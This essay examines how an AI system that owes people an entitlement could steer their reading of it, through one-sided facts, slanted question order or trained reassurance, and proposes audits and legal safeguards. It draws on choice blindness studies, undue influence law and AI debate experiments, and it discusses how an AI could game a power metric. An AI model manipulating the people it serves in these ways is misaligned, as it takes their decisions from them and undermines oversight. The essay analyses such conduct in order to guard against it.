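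The system could instead limit itself to influence it would be willing to disclose. This is close to Sunstein's remark that the mark of manipulation is often a justified sense of betrayal afterwards. The one-sided fact fails this test badly, because few holders would be moved by a figure if the system added that it had left out a worse figure for existing care in order to get the narrow reading. The sincere adviser could pass if it told the holder its opinion and presented its points as the case for that opinion, as an honest advocate does.

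Disclosure is a weaker protection when an influence works on people who know about it. Klenk imagines a marketing expert called Zaire, who starts to see advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly how and why the advertisers have targeted her, but she begins to doubt her plans anyway. In the experiment on sponsored books, labels did not significantly reduce the chatbot's influence. A system also can't disclose a habit that neither it nor its designers have detected. And because the system can predict the effect of a disclosure, it could word the disclosure to win the holder's trust.

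The selection rule is therefore the best of the three, because it identifies what is wrong with the chosen order and the sincere adviser as well as the one-sided fact. The other two are more useful for checking whether a system follows it.

### Does it matter, if everyone influences everyone?

A critic might say that this holds AI systems to a standard no human meets. The holder's parents shaped her idea of a full life, her sister argues with her about it, and advertisers have tried to influence it since she was a child. If her reading is still her own despite their influence, it is hard to see why an AI system's influence would make it any less so.

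Susser and colleagues answer that people can usually notice the influences around them, reflect on them and take them into account, and that hidden influence prevents this. This is only partly convincing, because nobody can recall, let alone assess, most of what shaped their values. Sunstein himself points out that countless choices depend partly on factors people are unaware of.

Some philosophers deny that manipulation threatens autonomy. Sarah Buss argues that a manipulated person still makes her own choice, and that manipulation and deception are often benign and even valuable, as in romance. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that someone can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous. It concludes that anyone who claims a technology reduces autonomy must show it by experiment.

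The critic is right that nobody's reading is free of influence, but the AI system, unlike the holder's sister, also owes the entitlement. According to the encyclopedia's summary, Patricia Greenspan holds that immoral manipulation violates the terms of the relationship between the people involved. A sister who exaggerates in an argument has different obligations from an insurer that exaggerates when describing its own policy. The holder's family, friends and advertisers also influence her in different directions, whereas one AI system could push millions of holders toward the same reading.

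We can object to steering by a duty-bearer without defining manipulation or showing that the steering undermines the holder's autonomy. Sophie Gibert argues that wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it infringes some other right. Critics doubt that this explains every case, but it fits this one well. The holder has the right to decide what the guarantee covers, and a system that chooses its words to produce the narrow reading is making that decision itself. Even if she reflects carefully, this is wrong for the same reason that it would be wrong for the system to interpret its own duty openly.

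Gibert's view also explains why the sincere adviser does wrong even if the narrow reading is better for the holder. The guarantee gave her the decision, and the adviser could have told her its opinion and let her decide. The trained habit may deprive her of the decision just as effectively, but nobody intended that, so the fault lies with whoever failed to check what the training produced.

### What existing rules cover

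Lawmakers can't wait for philosophers to agree, and Sunstein doubts they need to ban manipulation as such. He thinks the law rarely polices it because it takes so many forms and because a free society protects speech and markets. Existing rules tend to forbid something narrower, such as deception, or manipulation that causes serious harm.

The European Union's AI Act takes the second approach. As Akbulut and colleagues explain, Article 5 prohibits certain practices, including subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities, only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. So none of the five cases would breach Article 5 by its method alone. The one-sided fact would be the most likely breach, for instance if the system exploited a holder's failing memory and she lost a treatment that could have restored it. The chosen order and the sincere adviser might also be breaches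 in equally serious circumstances, but it would be harder to show that they used a prohibited technique. The requested recommendation does not seem to be a breach. The trained habit can do harm that nobody planned, so a test based on outcomes ought to suit it, but someone would still have to show that reassurance was a prohibited technique.

A test based on harm is awkward for entitlements because the holder's own reading determines what she is owed. A system that led her to a narrow reading could reply that it gave her everything she was entitled to. To find harm, a court would have to look at her health, or at the reading she would have given without the system's influence. Many small harms could also escape the test. Akbulut and colleagues point out that low-level harm to individuals may add up to large-scale harm to society.

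Google DeepMind's researchers use a broader definition when they test models. They define manipulation as deliberately circumventing or weakening a person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information, and they count the attempt as harmful even if it fails. This definition covers the one-sided fact, and also the chosen order if the order exploits a bias. It excludes the requested recommendation because its goal is open and it gives reasons. The sincere adviser is a borderline case, since the goal is hidden but the points may be sound.

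The trained habit isn't deliberate, so it falls outside the definition. The tests might still detect it, because they count manipulative cues in a model's replies whatever caused them. But the tests also showed that a system can steer people without using many such cues. The definition guides research but isn't binding. Other developers, including Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, have also begun mentioning manipulation or related ideas in public documents such as model cards and specifications.

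Older legal rules treat manipulation as similar to fraud. Posner argues that common-law courts and regulators have always regarded it as wrongful. He describes a manipulator who exploits a mistake for gain, which closely fits the case of the one-sided fact but not that of the sincere adviser, which gains nothing. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against "unfair and deceptive" trade practices, which might also cover the one-sided fact if a company ran the system. The case of the chosen order would be harder to cover, because the holder would have received every relevant fact.

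Whether a law could cover the trained habit depends largely on whether that law requires intent. According to Carroll, Chan and colleagues, most American laws on deceptive trade practices do not, but courts still treat intent as key evidence. Market manipulation has to be intentional to be illegal in the United States, but not in the United Kingdom. The British approach suits a system that steers people unintentionally, since nobody would have to prove intent.

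Even a well-drafted rule may be hard to enforce against a system that talks to each holder differently. Carroll, Chan and colleagues cite a warning by the legal scholar Willis about personalised advertising. Courts often ask how a reasonable person would understand an advertisement, but that test no longer works when a company aims the advertisement at a particular person at a particular moment. A company may also produce so many versions that it can't monitor them all or recover them later. A holder who complained about the one-sided fact would need to show what the system told her and what it left out, and she might be the only person who received that answer.

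## Testing whether a reading is the holder's own

If nobody can recover what an AI system told a holder, an auditor can't judge the system's conduct but can still ask what the holder's reading depends on. Holders control a reading to the extent that it would change if their values were different and would stay the same if their adviser's aims were different. Neither condition is enough alone. A holder who chooses her reading by tossing a coin meets the second condition but not the first, because her values don't affect the result.

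### Two sensitivities

Suppose researchers sort holders into those who value broad coverage and those who are content with less, then randomly assign each holder an adviser that favours either the broad or the narrow reading. The table gives invented figures for the share of holders who choose the narrow reading.

| Holders | Adviser favours broad | Adviser favours narrow | Effect of the adviser |
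|---|---|---|---|
| Value broad coverage | 20% | 70% | 50 points |
| Content with less | 40% | 90% | 50 points |
| Effect of values | 20 points | 20 points | |

The adviser's aim affects a holder's choice of reading two and a half times as much as the holder's own values do. If the four combinations of aim and values are equally common, someone who knows only that a holder chose "narrow" can guess her adviser's aim with 73% confidence, but her values with only 59%. These holders' control is largely nominal, even though the system must follow every answer they give.

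An auditor needs both figures, because a system that has learned through training to reassure everybody could show no adviser effect. But if its reassurance led 85% of the first group and 95% of the second to the narrow reading, values would make a difference of only 10 points, and the auditor would have a reason to investigate.

Researchers can assign advisers at random, but not values. People who value broad coverage may also be sicker or know more about new treatments, so those differences may explain some of the 20 points. Averages can also hide opposing shifts. If an adviser persuaded 30 holders in 100 to switch to "narrow" and another 30 switched to "broad" because it annoyed them, its measured effect would be zero.

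### Power across the values a person might have had

A similar idea appears in research on corrigible AI, meaning AI that helps people correct it. Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, propose building models whose overriding aim is to empower designated people, called principals, to guide, correct and control them. Max Harms has also tried to define power mathematically. His measure asks how much better things turn out, by a person's own values, when she acts on those values than when she acts on others drawn at random:

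power = E[*v*(outcome if she acts on *v*)] − E[*v*(outcome if she acts on *v*′)]

Here *v* scores outcomes by her values, *v*′ is the random alternative, and E is an average. In both terms, anything that would respond to her values directly, rather than through her actions, responds to *v*′ instead, so only her actions can make the terms differ. Harms imagines a queen whose servants read her body language and always serve her favourite food, whatever she orders. She eats well but has zero power. A system that gave each holder the coverage that suited her best, whatever she answered, would leave her in the same position.

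To apply the measure to the table, we score a holder 1 if her reading fits her values and 0 if it doesn't, and draw the alternative values from the two groups with equal probability. With the pro-narrow adviser, a holder who values broad coverage chooses "broad" 30% of the time. She would choose it 20% of the time if she acted on randomly drawn values, so her power is 0.1. Power is also 0.1 for the other three combinations of adviser and values. If 25% of the first group and 85% of the second would choose "narrow" without any adviser, power would be 0.3 without one, so both advisers have disempowered the holders. The measure detects this loss, but it doesn't show that the two advisers push in opposite directions.

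Harms later found a serious flaw in using the formula as a goal for an AI, which could raise its score by making the subtracted outcome worse. In the subtracted term, the person's actions match the values the AI can read from her directly, as they normally do in real life. An AI could therefore score well by ruining the world whenever it saw such a match. Harms still favours corrigibility as a goal, but he recommends keeping the formula only as a cautionary tale. The effect of values in the table would also make a bad training target, because a system could increase it by hiding evidence that would lead both groups to agree.

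Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to choose realistic goals, whose outcome isn't already settled, and achieve them reliably. They point out that most discussions of losing control focus on whether people can constrain what an AI does. A holder whose answer always binds the system has lost no control by that standard, but she may have lost a great deal under their definition, because it includes deciding what one wants in the first place. However, an auditor can't use the definition alone to distinguish a goal she set from one her adviser chose for her.

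### Four practical tests

The most direct test is to change the adviser, as in the table. The experiment on sponsored books similarly randomized which books the chatbot promoted. With a real guarantee, though, people given an adviser that works against them could lose a treatment, so their answers would have to be provisional. Two advisers from the same developer may also share a trained habit, so similar results would be weak evidence that the reading is the holder's own.

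Researchers could instead reword the question and see whether the reading changes. If holders answer "narrow" when asked what the promise originally covered and "broad" when asked what a full life requires today, whoever picks the question has a lot of influence over the reading. But those questions differ in meaning, so a person can sincerely answer them differently. Stable answers don't prove that the reading is the holder's own either, since a holder whom the system has thoroughly persuaded will give the same reading under any wording.

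Asking the holder again later helps because persuasion fades. Most of the AI's effect on opinions about British policy had faded within ten months, so a reading that a holder still gives a year later is less likely to come from one conversation. The test fails if she keeps talking to the system in the meantime. She may also change her answer for good reasons, such as falling ill.

The last test is to ask people who have had no contact with the system. Suppose 55% of them choose "narrow", compared with 80% of those it has advised. Some of that gap may be legitimate, because people without an adviser may not know what the treatment does. People who avoid AI may also differ from those who use it, although researchers could deal with this by randomly delaying some people's access. Finding people without contact would be a harder problem if AI systems run most institutions, because almost everyone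 may have dealt with one or have a relative who has.

### Why later approval is weak evidence

Experiments on "choice blindness" give a reason to distrust a much simpler test, which is to ask the holder afterwards whether she stands by her reading. In the first, published in 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two women's faces they found more attractive. On some trials, the researchers used a magician's trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why he or she had chosen it. The textbook chapter *Thinking and Intelligence* reports that the 120 students noticed only 13% of the switches immediately and mentioned about 10% more later.

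The effect extends to moral opinions. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements on a nine-point scale. A hidden paper slip then reversed two of the statements, so that the participants' ratings of them expressed the opposite opinion. Of the participants, 69% missed at least one reversal, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of something they had just said. People who reported strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing. People with an extreme view on a reversed statement did better, but they still missed 31% of the reversals when their rating was at either end of the scale.

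*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment during Sweden's 2010 election campaign. The researchers secretly altered 113 voters' answers to a survey about campaign issues. The voters corrected only 22% of the altered answers they had to explain, and 92% endorsed a false summary that placed them in the opposing camp. Their voting intentions then moved 15.9 points towards that camp on a 100-point scale, compared with 1.7 points in a control group. The researchers concluded that 48% were open to changing sides, but that includes 12% who were undecided both before and after. Only 10% switched from one side to the other. In a similar experiment in Argentina, reported in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, people detected 40% of the altered answers, and nobody who had initially backed a presidential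 candidate changed their vote.

Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, found that false beliefs about one's earlier answers, and the reasons people invent for those answers, can have lasting effects on political attitudes. *Lasting Political Attitude Change Induced by False Feedback About Own Survey Responses* describes changes that remained about a week later and were most prominent in people who had been free to explain themselves at length. Asking a holder to justify her reading could therefore entrench it, and waiting a week might not reveal that the reading wasn't her own.

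People are no better at this when they judge text written by AI. In the preprint *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people chose between pairs of AI replies and then explained their choices. In 200 cases, Wu swapped the chosen reply for the other before the participant explained the choice, and participants missed 91% of the swaps. One had chosen a reply about why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the accuracy of the other reply, which wrongly said that Lucifer is a planet. Having an AI system check the holder's reading may not help. Of the 15 language models Wu tested, nine almost always rejected a false claim about which reply they had chosen, as long as their earlier reasoning remained in the conversation. But when somebody described the choice correctly and pressed the model to abandon it, the median model did so 91% of the time.

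The main challenge to this research is that people may notice a switch and say nothing. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) tested this with 41 people, who each saw eight swapped photographs. They reported 56% of the swaps at the time and identified more afterwards, which brought the total to 92%. Their pupils also widened at swaps they hadn't mentioned. Nine of the ten people who reported nothing during the experiment said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of it.

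If this is right, people know their own choices better than the earlier experiments suggested. But that doesn't make approval better evidence, because a holder who notices a mistake and keeps quiet leaves the same record as one who agrees. She may be especially likely to keep quiet with a system she trusts. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues found in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (2025) that people reported more mismatches when the experimenter seemed less reliable.

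In choice blindness experiments, somebody falsifies the person's answer, which a rule against lying would forbid. Most steering doesn't involve this, because the holder really did give her reading. But the experiments show that people can sincerely defend an opinion they never formed, so a holder's approval of her reading shows only that she can defend it, and she might have given a different one with another adviser.

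### When the values themselves have changed

The tests so far take holders' values as given, so a system could steer readings by changing those values and still pass. Suppose that, as before, 25% of holders who value broad coverage and 85% of those content with less choose "narrow", and that the adviser's aims make no difference. If 30% of holders are content with less, 43% of all holders choose "narrow". If years of contact with the system raise that share to 70%, 67% do. In both cases, the effect of values is 60 percentage points and the adviser effect is zero.

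Harms tried to prevent this by penalising any difference between the values people have and those they would have had if the AI had done nothing. He concedes that the penalty would also discourage an AI from discussing the history of philosophy, and might lead it to make people unlearn what it had taught them. The penalty could also stop the AI from protecting people against manipulation by others. To avoid that last problem, he suggests comparing the two sets of values over one short step at a time. But this could easily miss a slow drift like the twenty small revisions described earlier, since each step would look harmless.

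### When advice should change the answer

A small effect of values isn't always a fault, because good evidence ought to move people whatever their values. If a trial showed that the new treatment was useless, an honest adviser would lead both groups to the narrow reading. An auditor therefore has to look at what evidence the holders received.

The adviser effect is a better guide, because whether a treatment works doesn't depend on what the adviser wants. Some of the effect may still be legitimate, since what counts as a "full" life is open to argument and two sincere advocates can give good reasons for different readings. Researchers could let some holders hear both advisers in random order. If these holders choose "narrow" equally often whichever adviser speaks last, the original 50-point gap probably came from what each adviser left out. If they usually side with the last adviser they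 heard, something other than the quality of the reasons is deciding their answer.

### A power the system never uses

A neutral AI system might have the power to steer people's readings without ever using it. The political philosopher Philip Pettit argues that freedom is non-domination, meaning that a person is unfree if someone else has unchecked power to interfere in her choices, even if they never use it. The standard example is a slave whose kind master lets him do as he pleases. The slave still depends on the master's goodwill, which could change. Pettit counts manipulation as interference, so on his view a holder may be dominated by an AI system that could move her reading by 50 points, however fairly it behaves. Swapping advisers suits this view well because it measures what a system could do to her reading as well as what her own system has done.

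Pettit's complaint doesn't extend to the holder's sister, who can also talk her into things, because the holder can argue with her, ignore her or ask somebody else, and this keeps the sister's power in check. A remote possibility of steering is a much smaller risk than a likely one, and a system with a long record of neutrality gives people little to fear. The complaint still applies to such a system, because the holder would be relying on the good character of the system or its developers. On Pettit's view, a holder who can dismiss the system and get advice elsewhere is freer than one who can't, even if both receive the same neutral advice and give the same reading.

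## Rules and advisers that protect the holder

Whoever sets up a holder's guarantee should let her dismiss the AI system and get advice elsewhere, if being able to do so makes her freer. They can also write rules that reduce what the system gains by steering her. The simplest rule is that no narrower reading of her entitlement takes effect without her consent. This stops the system from overriding her openly, but not from steering her, because a steered holder consents. People also consent to things they would rather refuse, even when nobody has tried to persuade them.

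### Why consent alone is weak

American police can search a person without a warrant if that person voluntarily agrees, and a court may later have to decide whether a reasonable person would have felt free to refuse. In *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent*, Sommers and Bohns (2019) tested how well outsiders can judge this. An experimenter asked students in a laboratory to unlock their phones and hand them over to be checked outside the room. Of the 103 students asked, 100 complied. Among students who only imagined the request, 28% thought they would comply and 14% thought a reasonable person would.

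In a second experiment, the experimenter told some students that they could refuse and that refusing would not affect their payment. Of these students, 83% still handed over their phones, compared with 90% of those who weren't told. The difference could be due to chance. Most of the students who were told understood that refusing carried no penalty. Sommers and Bohns conclude that people comply for social reasons that remain even when they know their rights.

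Later experiments have replicated the gap between prediction and behaviour. Sommers and Bohns (2024), in *Consent searches and underestimation of compliance*, asked people to let an experimenter read the search history on their phones. Only 27% of those who imagined the request said they would agree, but 92% of those who received it did. The gap also appeared with bag searches, in a more representative sample, and when people could earn money by predicting accurately.

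Telling a holder that she is free to refuse the narrow reading may therefore change little, just as labels did little to weaken the influence of the chatbot that promoted sponsored books. An auditor who later reads her "yes" will also tend to overestimate how free she felt. The comparison with the students isn't exact. They faced a person, and refusing an AI system may be less awkward, but they didn't depend on the experimenter for their medical care.

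### Undue influence and independent advice

English courts examine how a person came to consent. In *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge (AP)* (2001), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided eight appeals about wives who had put up their homes as security for their husbands' debts or business borrowing. In seven of them, the bank sought possession of the home and the wife argued in defence that her husband had used undue influence. Lord Nicholls, whose opinion all the judges supported, wrote that influence is undue when the resulting consent "ought not fairly to be treated as the expression of a person's free will". He thought no more precise definition was possible.

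A court can infer undue influence when one party to a transaction trusted the other with her affairs and the transaction calls for an explanation. The trusted party must then produce evidence that it didn't abuse her trust, and the worse the transaction is for her, the stronger this evidence must be. In some relationships, such as doctor and patient, courts assume without proof that one party had influence over the other. But ordinary transactions don't shift the burden of proof, since otherwise a parent would have to justify accepting a child's Christmas present.

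This rule would help a holder who can't recover what the AI system told her. Because she relies on the system for facts and her narrow reading saves it 9 units, the system, which has the records, would have to show how she reached that reading. The rule therefore makes one-sided facts and slanted questions risky for the system even if nobody can prove it used them.

The rule works less well against gradual change. A 3% cut is more like the Christmas present, so each of the twenty small revisions described earlier might need no explanation on its own, and a court or auditor would have to consider them together. The rule also leaves a gap when a system reassures everyone out of trained habit. Lord Nicholls said that undue influence means influence that someone has misused, and such a system hasn't obviously misused anything.

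Etridge also sets out what a bank must do before it accepts a wife's guarantee. The bank can explain the risks itself or rely on a solicitor. If it relies on a solicitor, it must write to the wife directly, ask her to choose one, and tell her that the solicitor's confirmation will stop her from later disputing that the documents bind her. It must also send the solicitor the relevant details of her husband's finances. The solicitor must meet her without her husband, explain in plain language that she could lose her home, and tell her that the decision is hers alone.

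A similar rule for entitlements would require the AI system to give its figures to an adviser chosen by the holder, who could notice that the figure for existing care was missing. But advice doesn't necessarily free someone from influence. Lord Nicholls accepted that a person may fully understand a transaction and still act under another's influence. He didn't require solicitors to confirm that a wife was free of such influence, since they usually couldn't find out and many wives would resent the questions.

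Advice can also become a formality that mainly protects the stronger party. The wives' lawyers called the existing system of advice a "charade". The court didn't go that far, but Lord Nicholls described the quality of the advice as the most disturbing feature of some of the cases. He still held that a bank may normally assume that the solicitor did the job properly. If the advice was inadequate, the wife can sue the solicitor, but the bank can still enforce the guarantee unless it knew or should have realised this. He also allowed the husband's solicitor to advise the wife if there was no conflict of interest, because a separate solicitor would cost more.

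In a later appeal reported by Estates Gazette, the bank could rely on a solicitor's confirmation even though the standard form was poorly worded. The Law Society's *Undue influence* tells solicitors to expect proper advice to take several chargeable hours, far more work than signing a form.

The AI system should bear the risk of bad advice about entitlements, so that a narrow reading lapses if the adviser did a poor job. The House of Lords protected banks from this risk partly because they would otherwise stop lending against family homes. An AI system that already owes the guarantee has a weaker claim to such protection, since the narrow reading would reduce what it owes and the holder loses nothing if that reading is rejected.

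### Reading unclear words in the holder's favour

Someone who drafts a promise can gain from vague wording if they later get the benefit of the doubt, so courts often read unclear terms against the drafter. In his concurring opinion in the US Supreme Court case *Washington v. Cougar Den* (2019), quoted on the university course page *Canons of Construction*, Justice Neil Gorsuch applied this reasoning to a treaty with the Yakama people because the United States had enjoyed "the power of the pen".

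American courts go further for treaties with Native nations. According to *Textualism and the Indian Canons of Statutory Construction*, courts must resolve ambiguities in favour of the Native parties and give the words the sense in which those parties would naturally have understood them. The second requirement already appears in an 1899 decision, reproduced by OpenJurist, which put the signatories' understanding of a treaty ahead of the technical meaning of its words.

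The U.S. Supreme Court applied the rule in *Herrera v. Wyoming* (2019). As described in the opinion, the Crow Tribe gave up most of its territory in 1868 in exchange for promises that included a right to hunt on "unoccupied lands of the United States". The government later created Bighorn National Forest on some of this land. According to Justia's summary, the court held that this hadn't made all of the forest occupied, because the Crow would have understood "unoccupied" to mean free of non-Indian residence or settlement. It left open whether particular areas of the forest were occupied and whether Wyoming could restrict hunting for conservation.

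The two parts of the rule can conflict when something new appears. Suppose a court had to decide whether "the means of a full life" covers the new treatment. Resolving doubts in the holder's favour leads to the broad reading. Asking what people understood when they received the promise could lead to the narrow one, since nobody had heard of the treatment then. Unless they understood the promise to cover later advances in medicine, the court would have to decide which part of the rule takes priority.

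The rule also depends on courts applying it. The US Supreme Court has sometimes ignored it, including in decisions that took away tribes' authority over nonmembers. Working out what signatories understood takes historical research, and a translation of their words may miss what they meant.

When the holder has the final say, such a rule can't replace her answer, but it can settle which reading applies when she hasn't given a clear answer. If she misses a deadline, the broad reading stands, so the system gains nothing from her silence. If two fair questions produce different answers, the broader answer stands until she has seen both questions and chosen an answer, so the system no longer benefits from choosing which question to ask.

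The four types of holder described earlier are equally common, and two are mixed types whose answers depend on the question. A system that could tell the types apart could get narrow readings from 75 holders in 100 by choosing each holder's question. If it must ask both questions and the broader answer stands, it gets them only from the 25 who always say "narrow", unless some holders of the mixed types later choose "narrow". The protection fails if the system can influence which questions count as fair. It also fails if the system has already changed what the holder wants, since she will then say "narrow" to both.

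### Making narrowing harder than broadening

Rules can also require more of a holder who wants to narrow her entitlement than of one who wants to broaden it. Here is an invented rule for the running example.

| | To broaden | To narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Who can start the process | The holder, at any time | The holder, at any time; the system, once a year |
| Answers needed | One | Two in a row, six months apart |
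| Independent advice | If she wants it | Before the second answer |
| What she compares the new reading with | Her current cover | Her current cover and the original promise |
| When it takes effect | At once | After the second answer |
| How she can reverse it | By the narrowing procedure | With one answer, at once |

American treaty law has a similar asymmetry. Cole explains in the *Stanford Law Review* that courts won't find that Congress has ended a treaty right unless it clearly expressed the intention to do so. But some treaty rights last only until a stated condition occurs, and Cole notes that the law is unclear about what happens then. The Crow's hunting right, for example, lasts "so long as game may be found". An AI system could exploit a similar gap by arguing that a guarantee of treatment has expired on its own terms because the treatment is no longer "needed", without the holder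 having to narrow anything. The stricter procedure should therefore cover claims that an entitlement has ended.

Requiring two answers protects the holder against repeated asking. Suppose she says "broad" nine times in ten and "narrow" otherwise, and her answers are independent. If a single "narrow" answer binds her permanently, a system that asks ten times has a 65% chance of getting one. If the system needs two in a row and can try for a pair ten times, its chance is about 10%. The limit of one attempt a year is also needed, because a system that could keep trying would eventually succeed.

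The delay helps against persuasion whose effect fades, though six months may be too short. The system must not keep raising the subject in the meantime. The holder may also repeat her first answer just to be consistent, so whoever asks again shouldn't remind her of it or make her defend it.

Reversing the reading later won't restore a memory that the treatment could have saved. The system should therefore keep providing the treatment until the holder gives her second answer, and she should be able to resume treatment without filling in forms if it stops. Delay and reversal do little against preference shaping, because a holder who has come to want less will confirm her answer and never reverse it.

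A minimum that she cannot waive limits this loss. Suppose the guarantee always includes treatment that prevents serious memory loss. She may decline the treatment, but she can't give up the right to ask for it next year. The system can't reduce her entitlement below this minimum, however it influences her. But somebody has to write and interpret the minimum, so the argument over what "a full life" means may become an argument over what "serious" means.

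A holder may also not know that the minimum exists, just as many tenants in Furth-Matzkin's study believed a void disclaimer. The system would need a duty to remind holders of the minimum and to provide it without waiting for them to claim it.

### Recording a reading before the AI advises

The holder could also write down her reading, and her reasons for it, before she discusses the guarantee with the AI system. She can return to this record later, and an auditor can use it to see how much her reading changed. The record can help reveal the effects of slanted facts and conversation, but not the effects of a slanted question if the system also worded the question she answered first.

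Recording an answer before consulting an AI doesn't prevent the AI from changing the person's mind. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked people to judge claims about COVID-19 as true or false and to record their answers before talking to an AI system. When people started with the right answer and a single AI adviser argued for the wrong one, they kept their answer only 49.3% of the time.

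But first answers shouldn't automatically take precedence. When people started with the wrong answer and the adviser argued for the right one, 74.7% corrected themselves. Holding them to their first answers would have kept them wrong, and the counterfactual method described earlier has the same weakness. It would be better to use the record to trigger further checks. If a holder moves from "broad" to "narrow" after the system's advice, she gets independent advice and a second question, and the system has to explain what it told her.

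The record becomes less useful over time, because once a holder has used the system for years, it has influenced every reading she has of her entitlements. The system could also use her written reasons to choose its arguments, though such information added little to persuasion in the short conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied.

### Paternalism, outdated readings and broad claims

These rules make an adult wait six months and take advice before she can do what she has already decided, which a critic could call paternalistic. But she can still choose the narrow reading, so the rules fit the principle Lord Nicholls set out in Etridge. He held that a wife may enter a bad transaction for her own reasons, and that a solicitor should not refuse to act merely because her decision is unwise, but only in exceptional cases where someone is obviously wronging her grievously.

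The unwaivable minimum is harder to defend. It usually does the holder no harm, because she doesn't have to use it. But if she sincerely thinks that nobody should be able to claim the treatment at others' expense, the rule overrides her view. That is a reason to keep the minimum small and to reserve it for losses she couldn't undo if she changed her mind.

The rules could also preserve readings that no longer make sense. A minimum that listed particular treatments would become outdated, as Treaty 6's "medicine chest" did. One defined by its purpose would be easier to keep current as medicine changes, but it would also give the system more room to argue about what it means. The two-answer procedure is less rigid because it delays a change by months rather than preventing it.

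The last objection is that the rules favour broad claims, and they do. Under the rule about conflicting answers, both mixed types of holder start with the broad reading, although some of them would have chosen the narrow one on reflection. Whether this bias is fair depends on who loses by it. If the system keeps whatever the holder gives up, it is reasonable to resolve doubts against the system, because it controls the questions and the information. But if the resources would have gone to other patients, the loss falls on them, and they may be as vulnerable as the holder. A neutral body should then decide how to share the treatment, and the reason for resolving doubts in the holder's favour largely disappears.

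Strong protections could also discourage generous promises, because someone who knows that a guarantee will be hard to narrow may offer a smaller one. Similarly, banks might lend less if they couldn't rely on a wife's signature. This is a good reason to settle the procedure before anybody makes the promise.

### When two advisers reveal more than one

Procedures give the holder time but don't inform her. Her own AI adviser could give her the facts, and it would cost far less than several hours with a solicitor. It would help most when a sole adviser could otherwise profit from giving her one-sided information.

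The earlier assessment with a blind spot gets 60 holders in 100 to choose the narrow reading, although that reading is right for only 30 of them. Suppose a rival adviser wants holders to choose the broad reading. Like the system, it must tell the truth, and it can investigate whatever the system left out. Both advisers tell every holder what they find. As before, a holder chooses the narrow reading only if she is at least 50% confident that existing care would serve her.

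| Latest disclosure | Holders still in doubt | Their confidence in existing care | Narrow readings in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system's assessment | 60 | 50% | 60 |
| The rival identifies one holder whom existing care would serve | 59 | 49.2% | 1 |
| The system identifies one holder whom it wouldn't serve | 58 | 50% | 59 |
| The rival identifies another whom it would serve | 57 | 49.1% | 2 |
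| The advisers have identified everyone | 0 | – | 30 |

The rival gains by identifying a holder who should choose "narrow", because the remaining holders become slightly less confident that "narrow" is right for them and all switch to "broad". The system then gains by identifying a holder who should choose "broad", because the remaining holders switch back to "narrow". As long as any holder is in doubt, one of the advisers gains by revealing more. The process stops only when all 100 holders know whether existing care would serve them, even though neither adviser set out to inform them.

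Real people don't all switch at exactly 50%, so the swings would be smaller. The result also requires that the advisers have opposite aims, that each can add to what the other has revealed, and that investigating takes few resources. A rival that also aimed for narrow readings would add nothing to the first assessment, and a rival without the system's medical data might have nothing to add.

### What happens when people judge AI debates

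Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Two systems argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debate helped when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't. But the same year, Kenton and colleagues found that when nothing was hidden from the judge, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

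In Rahman and colleagues' study, 68 people judged COVID-19 claims after hearing either two opposed AI debaters or a single AI adviser that argued for the right answer about half the time. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with the single adviser went from 61.4% to 60.0%. People with mainstream views about COVID-19 switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser, compared with 8.6% of debates.

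The newest human experiment, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters. About half the participants began with a false general belief about the topic. After a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance.

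Some of debate's larger gain may reflect its lower starting point, and 57.6% is not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. Debate seems to help, but a holder who relied on it alone would still often be wrong. In a pooled sample, 74% of people who reported being at least 75% confident after the debate were right, compared with 61% of everyone.

When a guarantee belongs to a group, voting after a debate seems to work better than discussing it. In a study by Carro and colleagues, group votes that gave more weight to confident people rose in accuracy from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people talk to each other after the debate added nothing. But a group that votes on more than two readings still has to decide the order of its votes.

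Having an AI system judge the debate for the holder would be riskier. With debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, but that of the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, which could be chance.

All of these questions had right answers, so debate could help a holder find out whether the treatment works. But the experiments don't show that it would help her decide what "full" should mean. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) also warns that tasks involving value judgments may behave differently from the ones it tested. On such questions, a debate may at best show the holder serious reasons for each reading and leave the choice to her.

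### Shared training, shared interests and unequal ability

Two advisers can be less independent than they look. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared a specialised judging model with language models from several companies. The specialised model was confidently wrong on 83 items, and the median verdict of three language models was the same wrong answer on 82 of them. Juries of these judges didn't clearly beat the best single judge on any of seven sets of items. Shared training data could explain this, but so could items that are hard for any judge or have the wrong answer marked as correct.

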